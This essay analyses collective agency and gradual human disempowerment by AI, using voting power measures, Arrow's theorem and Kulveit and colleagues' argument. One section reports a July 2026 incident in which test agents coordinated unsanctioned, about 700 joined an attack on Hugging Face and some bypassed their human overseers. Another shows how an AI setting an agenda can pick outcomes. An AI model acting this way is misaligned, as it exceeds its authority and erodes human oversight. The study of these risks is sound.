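Suppose that whenever a member of the housing association's board retires, an AI system takes the seat. The charter, the minutes and the voting rules stay the same, and after some years nine systems sit on the board.

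On List and Pettit's view, the association may well be the same agent throughout, because its charter, minutes and rules have already preserved it through earlier changes of membership. Brouwer and colleagues explain such persistence with an idea that the philosopher Kit Fine used to explain how a car survives the replacement of its parts. A collective consists of whoever fills its roles at a given time, arranged in a certain structure, and a governing principle determines the members and the structure over time. The association can survive all nine replacements if that principle allows machines to fill the roles, but if it requires board members to be tenants, the first replacement already violates it.

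The theories disagree on the separate question of whether the association is still "ours". If AI systems can't have the intentions that Bratman describes, the human "we" on the board ends with the eighth replacement, because the last person has nobody left to share an intention with. If they can, she still belongs to a "we" until she retires. On Searle's view, she could go on thinking "we are setting the rents" by herself, and be wrong. On Gilbert's view, if machines can't owe anything, each replacement removes a party from the commitment, which has ended by the time one person remains. On Velasquez's view, a board of nine machines has no members in whom an action could originate, so any real intentions behind its decisions belong to people outside it.

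The turning point comes earlier if we count votes. After the fifth replacement, the systems can outvote the people whenever all the systems vote alike, which might be often if one supplier provides them. The people may have lost real authority before that, if they had come to follow the systems' lead. For the hybrid agents of *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency*, the turning point is when people stop controlling the goals, which could happen at any number of machines.

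All these answers define "us" by who sits on the board, but the association exists for its tenants. The method of Jørgensen and colleagues suggests a test that is more useful to them than counting seats, which is whether the board's decisions would change if the tenants' preferences did, as the pollution levels changed with the citizens' preferences in the simulation. A board of nine people might fail this test, while nine machines might pass it if the tenants could instruct and dismiss them, though the machines would then be the tenants' representatives. The association could be a coherent agent whether or not its board passed. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit wants a mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents, partly to describe a whole that gains agency at the expense of its parts, but he hasn't found one that satisfies him.

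### A company with no members

US law may already allow software to control a company that has no owners. In the 2010s the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that this could be done with a limited liability company, whose owners, called members, can arrange its affairs largely as they like. Someone could set up the company, write an operating agreement that commits it to act on a piece of software's decisions, and then withdraw as its only member. Statutes commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for some time, but Bayern thought the agreement could override this. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, accepted that such companies were possible and warned that criminals would find them useful. The lawyer Matthew Scherer doubted that courts would read the statutes in a way their drafters had surely never intended.

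Even if Bayern is right, the software would not become a legal person. Fourie distinguishes legal personhood, a status that lets an entity hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to create or change rights and duties by acting. The company would have legal personhood, and the software would decide how the company acted. If the company were a landlord, a tenant could still sue it, but it would have no owner who could overrule or replace the software. Nobody else could do so either, unless the operating agreement gave them that power.

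### The agents of July 2026

In July 2026, many AI agents organised themselves without a charter or legal form. OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills and meant each of them to work alone. About 1,200 agents began using a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026), which draws on an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

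The agents developed conventions for showing who owned a task and for asking others to pause or stop. Some became coordinators and assigned work to other agents, which often delegated it further. When an agent's run ended, its successors took over its projects. Some agents also accepted setbacks to their own tasks to produce information useful to others. One agent promised to do this and then tried to put it off. Another told it to "please honor commit", and the first agent's recorded reasoning ends with a decision to comply.

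Grinbaum judges that this was "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". The agents had a shared store of information and projects that outlasted individual participants, which partly meets List and Pettit's conditions. But the collective had no clear boundary and no unified procedure for making decisions. When agents disagreed, nothing determined which view was the group's, and nothing kept its judgements consistent over time. It also had no leader who could have unified it, since the most visible coordinator was not the main one in the attack.

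The exchange with the agent that tried to put off its promise looks much more like what Gilbert describes, with one party holding another to a commitment. But it is weak evidence. The agents had learned words such as "commitment" and "veto" from human writing, and their recorded reasoning may not show what caused their behaviour. The investigators also relied on AI systems to pick out exchanges from a record too long for anyone to read, so it isn't clear how typical this one was. Nor can the record alone show whether the agents meet Jørgensen and colleagues' definition, which depends on what they would have done in other circumstances.

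On this evidence, the agents probably weren't a group agent, though smaller groups of them may have acted together. They still treated the collective as having authority. Sometimes they took their concerns to the message board instead of to the people running the test.

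## How can the human share in a collective decision be measured?

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes a more exact way to measure who runs a group than counting the seats on its board. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, an American research organisation. They build on social choice theory, the mathematics of how a group turns its members' preferences into one choice, to study what happens to the human part of a group as AI systems enter it.

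### Coalitions that can settle a question

Their model describes a group by its decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if its members settle the group's choice whenever they agree, whatever the others want. Suppose the housing association has a repairs committee of five people who decide by majority vote. Any three members are decisive, as are any four and all five, which makes 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 decisive coalitions. The ten coalitions of three are minimal, because none can lose a member and still be decisive.

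Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The distribution of decisive coalitions shows roughly how widely the group shares the power to decide. The size of the minimal coalitions shows how few participants a decision takes, and their composition shows how many of those participants are human. On the repairs committee, each person belongs to six of the ten minimal coalitions, and every minimal coalition has three members, all human.

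AI can change these numbers in three ways. In "human disenfranchisement", fewer people take part in deciding. If two members of the committee retire and nobody replaces them, there are only three minimal coalitions, each of two people. In "AI enfranchisement", AI systems gain a say, for instance by taking the empty seats. In "AI agenda control", people keep all the votes, but AI systems influence which options they vote on.

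### Replacing members one at a time

If AI systems take over seats on the repairs committee, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three, but their composition changes:

| Seats held by AI | All human | Two people, one AI | One person, two AI | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

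With two AI seats, the three people can still pass a motion by themselves, but only if they all agree. With three AI seats, the people need at least one AI's vote to pass a motion, while the AIs can pass any motion by themselves.

The number of all-human coalitions is a poor guide to how much each new AI seat matters. The first AI seat removes six of the ten, though any three of the four remaining people can still outvote everyone else. The third removes only one, but after that people can no longer win a vote without an AI's support. Moon and Boudreaux hope that their metrics will help detect an accelerating loss of human agency, but on this committee the number of all-human coalitions falls most with the first AI seat, which matters least.

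The human share also depends on the voting rule. If a repair needed four votes out of five, two AI seats would be enough to prevent the three humans from approving one on their own. The two AI members could block a repair but couldn't order one by themselves. How much power this gives them depends on what happens when nothing passes. If the association's contract with its software supplier renews automatically unless the committee votes to end it, the AI members can keep the contract going by voting against ending it.

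### Seats that always vote alike

So far the AI members have counted as separate voters, but two copies of one model reading the same papers might vote the same way every time. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few companies and models will probably dominate at first, so those few models may in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make.

The Banzhaf index, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this difference. A participant has a "swing" in every coalition that wins with her and would lose without her. Her share of power is her number of swings divided by the total for all participants. If the five members of the repairs committee vote independently, each has six of the 30 swings, or a fifth of the power, so two AI members together have two-fifths.

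If the two AI members always vote alike, they can be treated as one participant with two votes. The three people are Amir, Beth and Carol. The AI pair has a swing when exactly one or exactly two people join it. Each case can happen in three ways, so the pair has six swings. It has no swing when nobody joins it, because the motion fails anyway, or when all three people do, because the motion would pass without it. Amir has two swings, one when he alone joins the pair and one when he joins Beth and Carol against it. By the same reasoning, Beth and Carol have two each. The pair therefore has 6 of the 12 swings, or half the power, with two of the five seats. Each person's share has fallen from a fifth to a sixth, although the voting rule and the number of seats are the same.

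If a third AI member joins the pair and always votes with it, the three have a majority, so the two remaining people have no swings. They can argue and vote but can't change any result.

The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is seldom true of a real committee. If Amir, Beth and Carol agree about nearly everything, the AI pair will rarely decide anything. A record of voting alike also doesn't prove that two members form a bloc, because members will vote alike when the right choice is obvious, as when all five can see water coming through the ceiling. Treating the AI members as one participant requires a reason to think they would still have agreed if the cases had been different.

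If the AI pair holds half the power, whoever controls the model may also hold that half. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* distinguishes between power concentrating in a small group of people and humans losing power entirely. The Banzhaf count is the same in both cases, but in the first the tenants would need to complain to the supplier, while in the second they might have nobody to complain to.

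### The end state and Arrow's theorem

Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The three AI members who always vote alike form such a coalition. The idea is closely related to the best-known theorem of social choice theory, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951.

Arrow looked for a rule that would turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. He asked that the rule meet three conditions:

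1. The group's ranking is consistent. If it puts roofs above boilers and boilers above lifts, it puts roofs above lifts.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
3. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two.

He proved that the only rules that meet all three make one member a dictator, whose preferences the group follows whatever the others want.

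A common proof works by shrinking a decisive coalition. By the second condition, all the members together are decisive. Take any decisive coalition of two or more, split it into two parts, and suppose that people rank three repairs as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part of the coalition | Roofs | Boilers | Lifts |
| The other part | Boilers | Lifts | Roofs |
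| Everyone else | Lifts | Roofs | Boilers |

Both parts of the coalition prefer boilers to lifts, so the group must too. If the group also ranks roofs above lifts, it has sided with the first part against everybody else. If it doesn't, lifts rank at least as high as roofs, so boilers, which rank above lifts, must also rank above roofs. The group has then sided with the second part against everybody else. Either way, one part of the coalition has prevailed alone. A further step shows that a set of people that can prevail alone on one pair of options is decisive on every pair. Repeating the argument shrinks the coalition until one person is left.

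Arrow's theorem shows which rules are possible. It doesn't describe change over time, so it gives no reason to expect that a committee with many minimal coalitions will move towards having only one. Moon and Boudreaux's claim that AI could push institutions in that direction needs evidence about institutions.

Having only one minimal decisive coalition isn't always a bad sign. A jury that must be unanimous has only one, made up of all twelve jurors, and every juror still has a say. A single coalition is alarming only if it leaves people out, so its membership matters more here than the number of coalitions.

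In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave the end state. The AI systems would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing the systems from so many decisions would be costly and complicated. The first reason follows fairly directly from the model if "every choice" includes the choice of who may vote. Two people on a committee with three allied machines can't outvote them to take a seat back. A regulator or a court might still take it back for them, so the committee is permanently stuck only if the institutions around it are too. Counting coalitions can't establish the other two reasons, which depend on people's skills and the cost of removing the systems.

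### Who sets the order of the votes

Majority voting has no dictator, so it must break at least one of Arrow's conditions, and it breaks consistency. Suppose a committee has three members, with Amir's preferences in the top row of the last table, Beth's in the middle and Carol's at the bottom. Amir and Carol prefer roofs to boilers, Amir and Beth prefer boilers to lifts, and Beth and Carol prefer lifts to roofs. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences run in a circle.

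The association can afford only one of the repairs, so the committee needs some way to break the circle. Suppose that an AI system draws up the agenda. The committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers or lifts | Boilers | Boilers or roofs | Roofs |
| Lifts or roofs | Lifts | Lifts or boilers | Boilers |
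| Roofs or boilers | Roofs | Roofs or lifts | Lifts |

The option that enters the voting last wins, so the system picks the winner by choosing the order, even though only people vote and all three minimal winning coalitions consist of people.

The voters might anticipate this. If the first vote is between boilers and lifts, Beth can work out that boilers would go on to lose to roofs, which she likes least. She does better by voting for lifts, her second choice, which will then beat roofs. If all three voters think ahead like this, the last option no longer wins. But each of the three orders leads to a different winner, so a system that can predict how they will vote can still pick the winner by choosing the order.

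This power over the order depends on a cycle. If each of the three people is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, only 12 of the 216 combinations, or one in 18, produce a cycle. In every other case, one option beats both of the others and wins in any order.

Leaving an option off the list, known as agenda control, is a more reliable method. If Amir, Beth and Carol all wanted new lifts most, but the system listed only roofs and boilers, they would have to choose between those two. Boudreaux considers agenda control the most subtle of the three routes because people wouldn't know about the missing options.

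One can include this power in a count of coalitions by treating the system as a participant. Suppose a repair goes ahead only if the system lists it and at least two of the three people vote for it. The system is then needed in all four winning coalitions and each person in two, so the system has four of the ten swings. That gives it 40% of the power, as much as two of the people together, although it casts no vote. This figure holds only if nobody else can put an item on the list. If any member can propose a repair at the meeting, two people can again approve one without the system, as long as one of them thinks of it.

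### What a count of coalitions leaves out

The town's planning committee has nine members and decides by majority, so if all nine vote, it has 126 minimal coalitions of five. All of them consisted entirely of people when the members argued over each application, and they still do when software drafts every decision. Counting coalitions from the written rule therefore measures formal authority and can miss a loss of real authority.

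Some institutions have no clear rule for making decisions. In a ministry, a policy may pass through six officials, any of whom may be able to delay, amend or quietly drop it. Moon and Boudreaux consider their metrics applicable to a wide variety of decision-making processes. That seems right for boards, panels of judges and anything else that ends in a vote. To apply the metrics to the ministry, someone would first have to guess who could stop or force through a policy, and the results would be no more accurate than that guess.

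Persuasion is harder to count than votes or agendas, because an AI adviser can have real authority without holding a seat. A persuasive human chair with no vote can too, so counting votes had this weakness before AI. The weakness becomes more serious if all five members consult the same system before the meeting.

The model also treats all humans as one side. If the last all-human coalition on the repairs committee consists of a tenant, the finance director and a builder who never agree with one another, it can win only in theory. The tenant might get more of what she wants from a coalition with two machines. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, distinguishes several kinds of disempowerment that the model groups together. A few people may gain power over everyone else, all the participants may get stuck in a situation that none of them wanted (such as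 an arms race), or human influence in general may fade. The composition of coalitions measures the last kind well but can miss the first. Suppose two of the five people on the repairs committee retire and nobody replaces them. Any tenants who relied on those two are no longer represented, and the three who stay become more powerful, since each would cast the deciding vote in half of all equally likely cases instead of three-eighths. Yet every minimal coalition is still entirely human, so the measure doesn't register the change.

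Social choice theory can also measure how much the tenants' preferences influence a decision. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat an AI system as a rule that turns people's preferences into an outcome, and ask how the outcome changes when those preferences change. If five machines sat on the repairs committee and voted as the tenants instructed, all ten minimal coalitions would consist of machines, but the tenants would be deciding. Bachmann and colleagues look for such influence at every stage of a system's development, starting with whether anyone should build and deploy it. Their approach requires a decision about how much weight each group's preferences should get, and the human share has no single value until that decision is made. They think people should make it democratically.

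### Watching how people decide

An investigator who doesn't know the real decision rule can still watch people at work. Boudreaux suggests asking how often they override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether the system has authority over one task or many. He is more interested in trends than in any single measurement, because each act of delegation may make sense by itself.

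A low override rate can mean that reviewers have stopped checking or that the system is good. Suppose one system makes 2 bad recommendations in every 100 and its reviewer catches both. Another makes 20 and its reviewer catches 2. Both reviewers override 2% of recommendations, but the second misses 18 bad ones. A falling rate is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the system has improved or that the reviewer has given up. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in real life, makes the related point that an individual's deference to a system is not in itself a problem or a sign of disempowerment. One way to tell the two reviewers apart is to plant errors and see who notices, as some experiments on human reviewers do.

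Time per decision is also misleading. If a committee approves 40 drafts in 80 minutes, the average of two minutes doesn't show whether it glanced at all of them or spent most of the time on two big cases. Longer meetings don't necessarily mean a larger human share either, since members might spend the extra time reading longer reports that the software wrote.

It is easy to list the tasks a system has authority over, but hard to tell from the list how much influence it has on what the association does. A system that books contractors, sends reminders, files invoices and answers routine letters has very little influence, while one that only chooses which repairs reach the committee may have a great deal. It also matters whether people can take the task back.

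Trends in general need a similar caution. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the control problem as a gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, and C_control is people's and institutions' capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt it. They admit that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the equation is a way of thinking and nobody can yet calculate G. Even with perfect measurements, a widening gap might leave an adequate margin of safety, and a steady one might already be too wide. The same is true of override rates. A decline from 10% to 5% matters only if people are now missing cases that they needed to catch.

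RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Researchers already have some tests of how AI affects a person's agency. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) evaluates how well AI assistants support agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in their environment. But an assistant could do well on such a test and still weaken a group. For example, it might help Amir, Beth and Carol each form and defend their own view, but also write the list of repairs they vote on. Boudreaux told RAND that in many ways his agency has grown with AI, because he can now write apps and build simulations he never thought he could. But he writes down his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

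## Why might institutions stop needing people?

Counting coalitions can show that people have lost seats on a committee, but not why anyone would give the seats away. Kulveit and colleagues offer a reason. They think that large institutions have served people fairly well because they could not run without people, and that AI is removing this need. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, although nothing guarantees that they will.
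2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, shopping and striking, and the systems also depend on people's labour and thought.
3. If the systems depend less on people, both of these weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make failures in the others worse.
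6. If enough of them fail together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. In the extreme case, they can't even keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues call a system "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies what people want. Alignment is explicit when it comes from deliberate steering and implicit when it comes from the system's dependence on people. A bus company that wants its drivers to work sixteen-hour shifts may face complaints from passengers, which are a form of explicit steering. It also has to let the drivers sleep, whether or not anyone complains, because exhausted drivers crash buses. Driverless buses would remove this implicit constraint.

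The third step is easiest to accept for strikes. A strike works only because the employer needs the strikers, so it loses its force when the employer no longer needs them. The step is harder to accept for votes, since a pensioner's vote counts as much as a bus driver's. Votes would weaken too only if governments have honoured them partly because they needed people's cooperation in other ways. Much of the argument depends on this historical claim. Kulveit and colleagues observe that implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. This also means that nobody has direct evidence of how such a society would behave.

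### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century. These shares can't be added together, because the first measures spending and the second measures income. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, and firms produce what people will buy. A customer can rely on finding coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas all have their own reasons to supply it, and because she has wages to pay for it.

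Earlier machines did not break this loop. The calculator took over arithmetic, but people still had to decide which sums were worth doing. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, think AI may be different because it can take over those decisions too, which would leave displaced workers without more complex work to move into. Labour's share of income has survived a century of new machines, which is some evidence against this view. Their argument requires AI to become able to do nearly everything people are paid for, since people could otherwise move into the work that remained.

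Wages could rise for a while even if institutions eventually stop needing people. In one simplified model, wages grow at first and then collapse before machines have taken over the last task. But the model assumes that the fraction of tasks left to people falls to zero within a fixed time, so it shows what full automation might do to wages but gives no reason to expect full automation.

Employers have several reasons to replace people with AI. They can copy a trained system for the price of the computing, while every new employee needs years of training, and they pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for software. Expecting automation may also speed it up. A student who thinks software will be drafting contracts by the time she qualifies has less reason to study contract law, and the resulting shortage of lawyers gives firms another reason to buy the software.

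In the relative version of economic disempowerment, labour's share of GDP falls towards zero and people live well on dividends or state payments, but a growing share of the economy serves AI operations, for example by building computing infrastructure. In the absolute version, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. Most people might then be unable to afford food and housing, even if entertainment were almost free.

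### Why firms delegate when they would rather not

Suppose two insurance companies share a market, and each must decide whether its claims handlers keep approving payouts or a system does it alone. If both make the same choice, each earns 4. If only one delegates, it settles claims faster and more cheaply, takes customers from the other and earns 7, while the other earns 1. The managers of both firms would also rather keep people in the process, and they value this at 2. The table gives the first firm's total, then the second's:

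| | Second firm keeps people | Second firm delegates |
|---|---|---|
| First firm keeps people | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| First firm delegates | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each firm gains 1 by delegating, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore delegate and end up with 4 each, although each would have had 6 if both had kept people. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The trap would disappear if the managers valued human involvement at more than 3, or if firms were fined more than 1 for delegating, because each firm would then do better to keep its people. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, but don't estimate its size.

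They also give a version of the argument that doesn't depend on what managers want. A firm whose managers would never delegate earns only 1 against a rival that does, and may go out of business. After enough of these failures, only firms that delegate are left. The argument works where rivals can take each other's customers. It is less convincing for a town's planning committee, which has no competitor, though a tight budget could push the committee to delegate too. States do compete, above all militarily, but a badly run state can survive long next to a well-run one.

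According to *Who's in Charge?*, people will at first compete against teams of people and AI assistants, and probably not against fully autonomous rivals. Those teams might win because they are faster, even if their work expressed values that people working alone would not have chosen. Institutions could then start to drift from what people want even while people still held every post.

Competition might eventually leave people out as customers too. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another and gradually use up resources that people need to live but machines don't. In a later version by Critch and Stuart Russell, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, the companies prefer to deal with other fully automated companies because the deals go through faster. Once the companies can supply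 and sell to one another, they have no commercial reason to protect people. Neither scenario is a model with measured quantities. In 2024 Critch gave a personal estimate of 50% for the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result.

### Culture

Culture is harder to assess than the economy because it shapes the preferences people use to judge it. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, practices and works of art as variants that compete to spread. Harmful variants can spread as well as useful ones, but they have always needed people to pass them on, which limits the damage. A sect that forbade eating, for example, would die out with its members. If AI systems can create, select and pass on cultural material among themselves, a variant could survive even if no people did.

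Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported them, and the reports became part of later models' training data. Llama 3.1 405B, from a different company, behaves similarly after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues consider the actual harm small. The case shows that a persona can pass from one model to another through human culture. But Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that culture can do without people.

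As an example of relative disempowerment in culture, they point to Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped many Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures remain marginal within modern states. Human culture as a whole could similarly flourish while having little influence on what happens.

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that cultural disempowerment makes itself hard to notice. People notice when they can't find work, but someone whose values have drifted under the influence of AI experiences only a change in what she wants. This is conjecture, and it is difficult to test because if contentment can be a symptom of the loss, no survey of contented people could count against the theory. Sahoo proposes an index that would avoid this problem by combining measures of how much culture people make, how much of its distribution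 they control, how much they interact with each other and how diverse AI's output is. The paper doesn't calculate the index for any country, and most of the index would measure how much cultural work people had handed over rather than whether they had lost their say.

### The state

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, think this need explains much of what states do for people. A government that wants a skilled workforce pays for schools, and one that wants a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If taxes came mainly from AI profits and machines did the policing, a government would lose less by ignoring its people and have less to fear from their protests.

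The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, defends the argument but doubts that the link between taxes and representation is crucial. He thinks ordinary people's influence depends more on their ability to resist a government that pushes them too far, for example by rebelling or not turning up for work. If he is right, automating the army and the police matters more than who pays the taxes.

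Being needed has often brought people very little. Weber made this point about slaves, who, like serfs, did essential work for masters who gave them no say. Kulveit and colleagues make the more modest claim that even the worst regimes had to keep enough people alive and working, and collapsed if they failed. Dependence may therefore explain why people survived under bad governments better than why some of them got the vote.

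### States that live on oil

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies largely on outside income, such as oil revenue, instead of taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues use such countries to illustrate what happens when a state needs its citizens less. The government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and people who pay no tax take less part in politics.

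Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. It found at least tentative support for three explanations. Low taxes and generous spending may reduce people's demand for a say in government, oil money can pay for repression, and growth from oil may not bring the changes in education and work that tend to accompany democracy.

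Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil states differ from other states in many ways besides oil. They followed individual countries over long periods and did not find that countries became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Many of their results suggested the opposite. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took over profits that had gone to foreign companies.

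The oil comparison is therefore suggestive at best. If Andersen and Ross are right, it also matters who collects the money, and AI profits may go to companies before they reach any government. The comparison may understate the danger in one respect, because oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries, and AI could do that work too.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extended the comparison in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), arguing that powerful actors who can get their income from AI will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, much as some governments with oil have. In their version, whoever controls the AI wins, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think that people as a whole might lose control. The evidence from oil fits Drago and Laine's version better, because some people still rule in every rentier state.

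### A model of institutions losing the ability to decide

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to put numbers on the decline. Governments tend to respond to visible crises and neglect slower risks. Sahoo expects AI systems that select information for the attention it attracts to strengthen this habit. Human deliberation then looks slow and expensive, so officials delegate more, and they gradually lose the ability to take decisions back. The model describes an institution's capacity to contest AI recommendations, C, from one year to the next:

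C(t + 1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − αU(t))

D is the share of decisions delegated to AI, and U is 1 if the institution doesn't use its own capacity and 0 if it does. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. At these rates, an institution that delegates every decision and never uses its own judgement loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year, and has about 6% left after fifteen years. Sahoo places the point of no return at 15 to 20 years with these rates, or 40 to 50 years with slower ones.

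Nothing in the equation lets capacity grow, so an institution in this model can never hire an expert or retrain its staff. The model assumes the decline and calculates only how fast it would happen. Sahoo took the rates from research on outsourcing, forgetting and people's reliance on AI, not from governments that had handed their decisions to AI. A check against the US federal budget also seems to contain an error. Sahoo puts spending on prevention in 2007 at $150 billion, or about 86% of all federal spending, but the total that year was roughly $2.7 trillion, so the share would be about 5%.

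More fundamentally, researchers don't yet agree on exactly what to model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and considers one necessary even for military systems alone.

### How losses spread from one system to another

People can try to use one system to correct another, for example by having the state regulate companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can also run the other way. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence government policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same, and each success would give them more money for the next campaign.

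Correcting the problem in one part of society can also move it to another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People no longer need wages, but they now depend on the state and lose some of the economic leverage they had when it relied on taxing them. If they respond by strengthening democracy, the state becomes more sensitive to public opinion, and so more exposed to AI's influence on culture.

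None of this makes failure inevitable. Links between systems can spread repairs as well as harm, as when voters force a government to break up a monopoly. Kulveit and colleagues show that people can't count on such rescues, but not that they will fail.

### Would loyal AI systems warn people in time?

In the comments on Kulveit and colleagues' LessWrong post, one reader doubted that such a failure is plausible if each AI system reliably does what its user intends, at little extra cost, since people could ask their systems where things were heading and what to do about it. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* similarly thought that gradual disempowerment is exactly the sort of problem that "corrigible" AI would solve. Corrigible AI is, roughly, AI that helps people correct it.

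Another reader of the post answered with a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". An AI system that follows a person's preferences doesn't give her wisdom she lacks. If she would rather not question her beliefs, the system won't press her to, and she may come to harm even though it did everything she wanted. A system that did press her might serve her better, but she would have less control over it.

Good advice also wouldn't stop the two insurance companies from delegating. Each firm's adviser would correctly report that delegating is more profitable whatever the other firm does. Loyal AI would be a good remedy for ignorance and perhaps for the cost of bargaining, so it might help the firms negotiate an agreement to keep people in the process. But it couldn't by itself make them keep the agreement. Each firm would still need a way to check that the other was complying, and a penalty if it wasn't.

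### Who would own the machines?

If people still own the companies, they should still get the profits. In the same discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' post, a co-author said that many chief executives don't seem to understand most of what happens in their companies, and admitted knowing very little about what the companies in their own share portfolio were doing. A reader agreed, but said that companies mostly serve their shareholders anyway, and that shareholders can spend the money on anything they like. The reader asked how shareholders would lose that purchasing power. On this view, the more likely result is that a few people become very powerful, rather than that everyone loses control.

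Mowshowitz thinks the argument must also assume that owners will let AI systems run without direct human control because this is more efficient, and that owners who refuse will lose to those who don't. But an owner can let a machine manage a business and still collect the dividends. People would lose out as owners only if the machines also ended up deciding what happens to the profits.

Competition could lead institutions to stop needing people if owners' spending slowed their companies' growth. Suppose two equally large funds each earn 20% a year. The owners of the first spend half of the return, so their fund grows by 10% a year, while the second reinvests everything and pays nobody. After twenty years, the first fund is almost seven times its original size and its owners are rich, but its share of the combined wealth has fallen from 50% to 15%. This would be relative disempowerment, and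 it could happen without theft or AI disobedience. It requires the law to allow a fund that never has to pay a person, and governments not to tax that fund's growth. In the LessWrong exchange, the co-author expected the safeguard concerning AI rights to start breaking down first.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who owned the most important assets of their era but still lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. The precedent is only partial, because the aristocrats lost out to other people. It is better evidence that today's owners could be replaced than that machines would replace them.

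### Work that people could still do

Economists have another reason to doubt that people will become useless. According to the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or carry out 10 building inspections in an hour, while a person can write one report or carry out two inspections. An inspection takes the machine as long as writing ten reports, but takes the person only half as long as writing one. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense to leave inspections to the person.

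This may preserve jobs without preserving wages. The person's two inspections would take the machine 12 minutes, so nobody will pay her more than the price of 12 minutes of machine time. She can earn at most £10 an hour if an hour of machine time costs £50, and at most £1 if the price falls to £5. Reports and other things that machines make would presumably become cheaper too, so she could still buy plenty of them. But her rent might not fall, particularly if data centres were competing for the land.

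She would also have less bargaining power, because her employer could buy the 12 minutes if she went on strike. Comparative advantage is therefore a good reply to the claim that people will have no work, but a weak one to the claim that they will have no bargaining power.

### Rights without economic need

Rights can evidently outlast the conditions that helped produce them. Many people have rights although no employer needs their work. Pensioners vote, often in large numbers, and people too ill to work can sue their government. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it remained one when the oil revenue arrived.

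Defenders of the argument can reply that these people live among others whose work is needed. A government that took away pensioners' votes would anger their working children, along with everyone who expects to grow old. No country has yet tested whether rights survive when hardly anyone's work is needed. Kulveit and colleagues claim that a government would then lose less by taking rights away, which is plausible. But the government might still not want to, and courts and voters might not let it. Norway's experience suggests that institutions established early can last, so a country's starting position may matter a great deal.

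### Markets and bureaucracies already steer society

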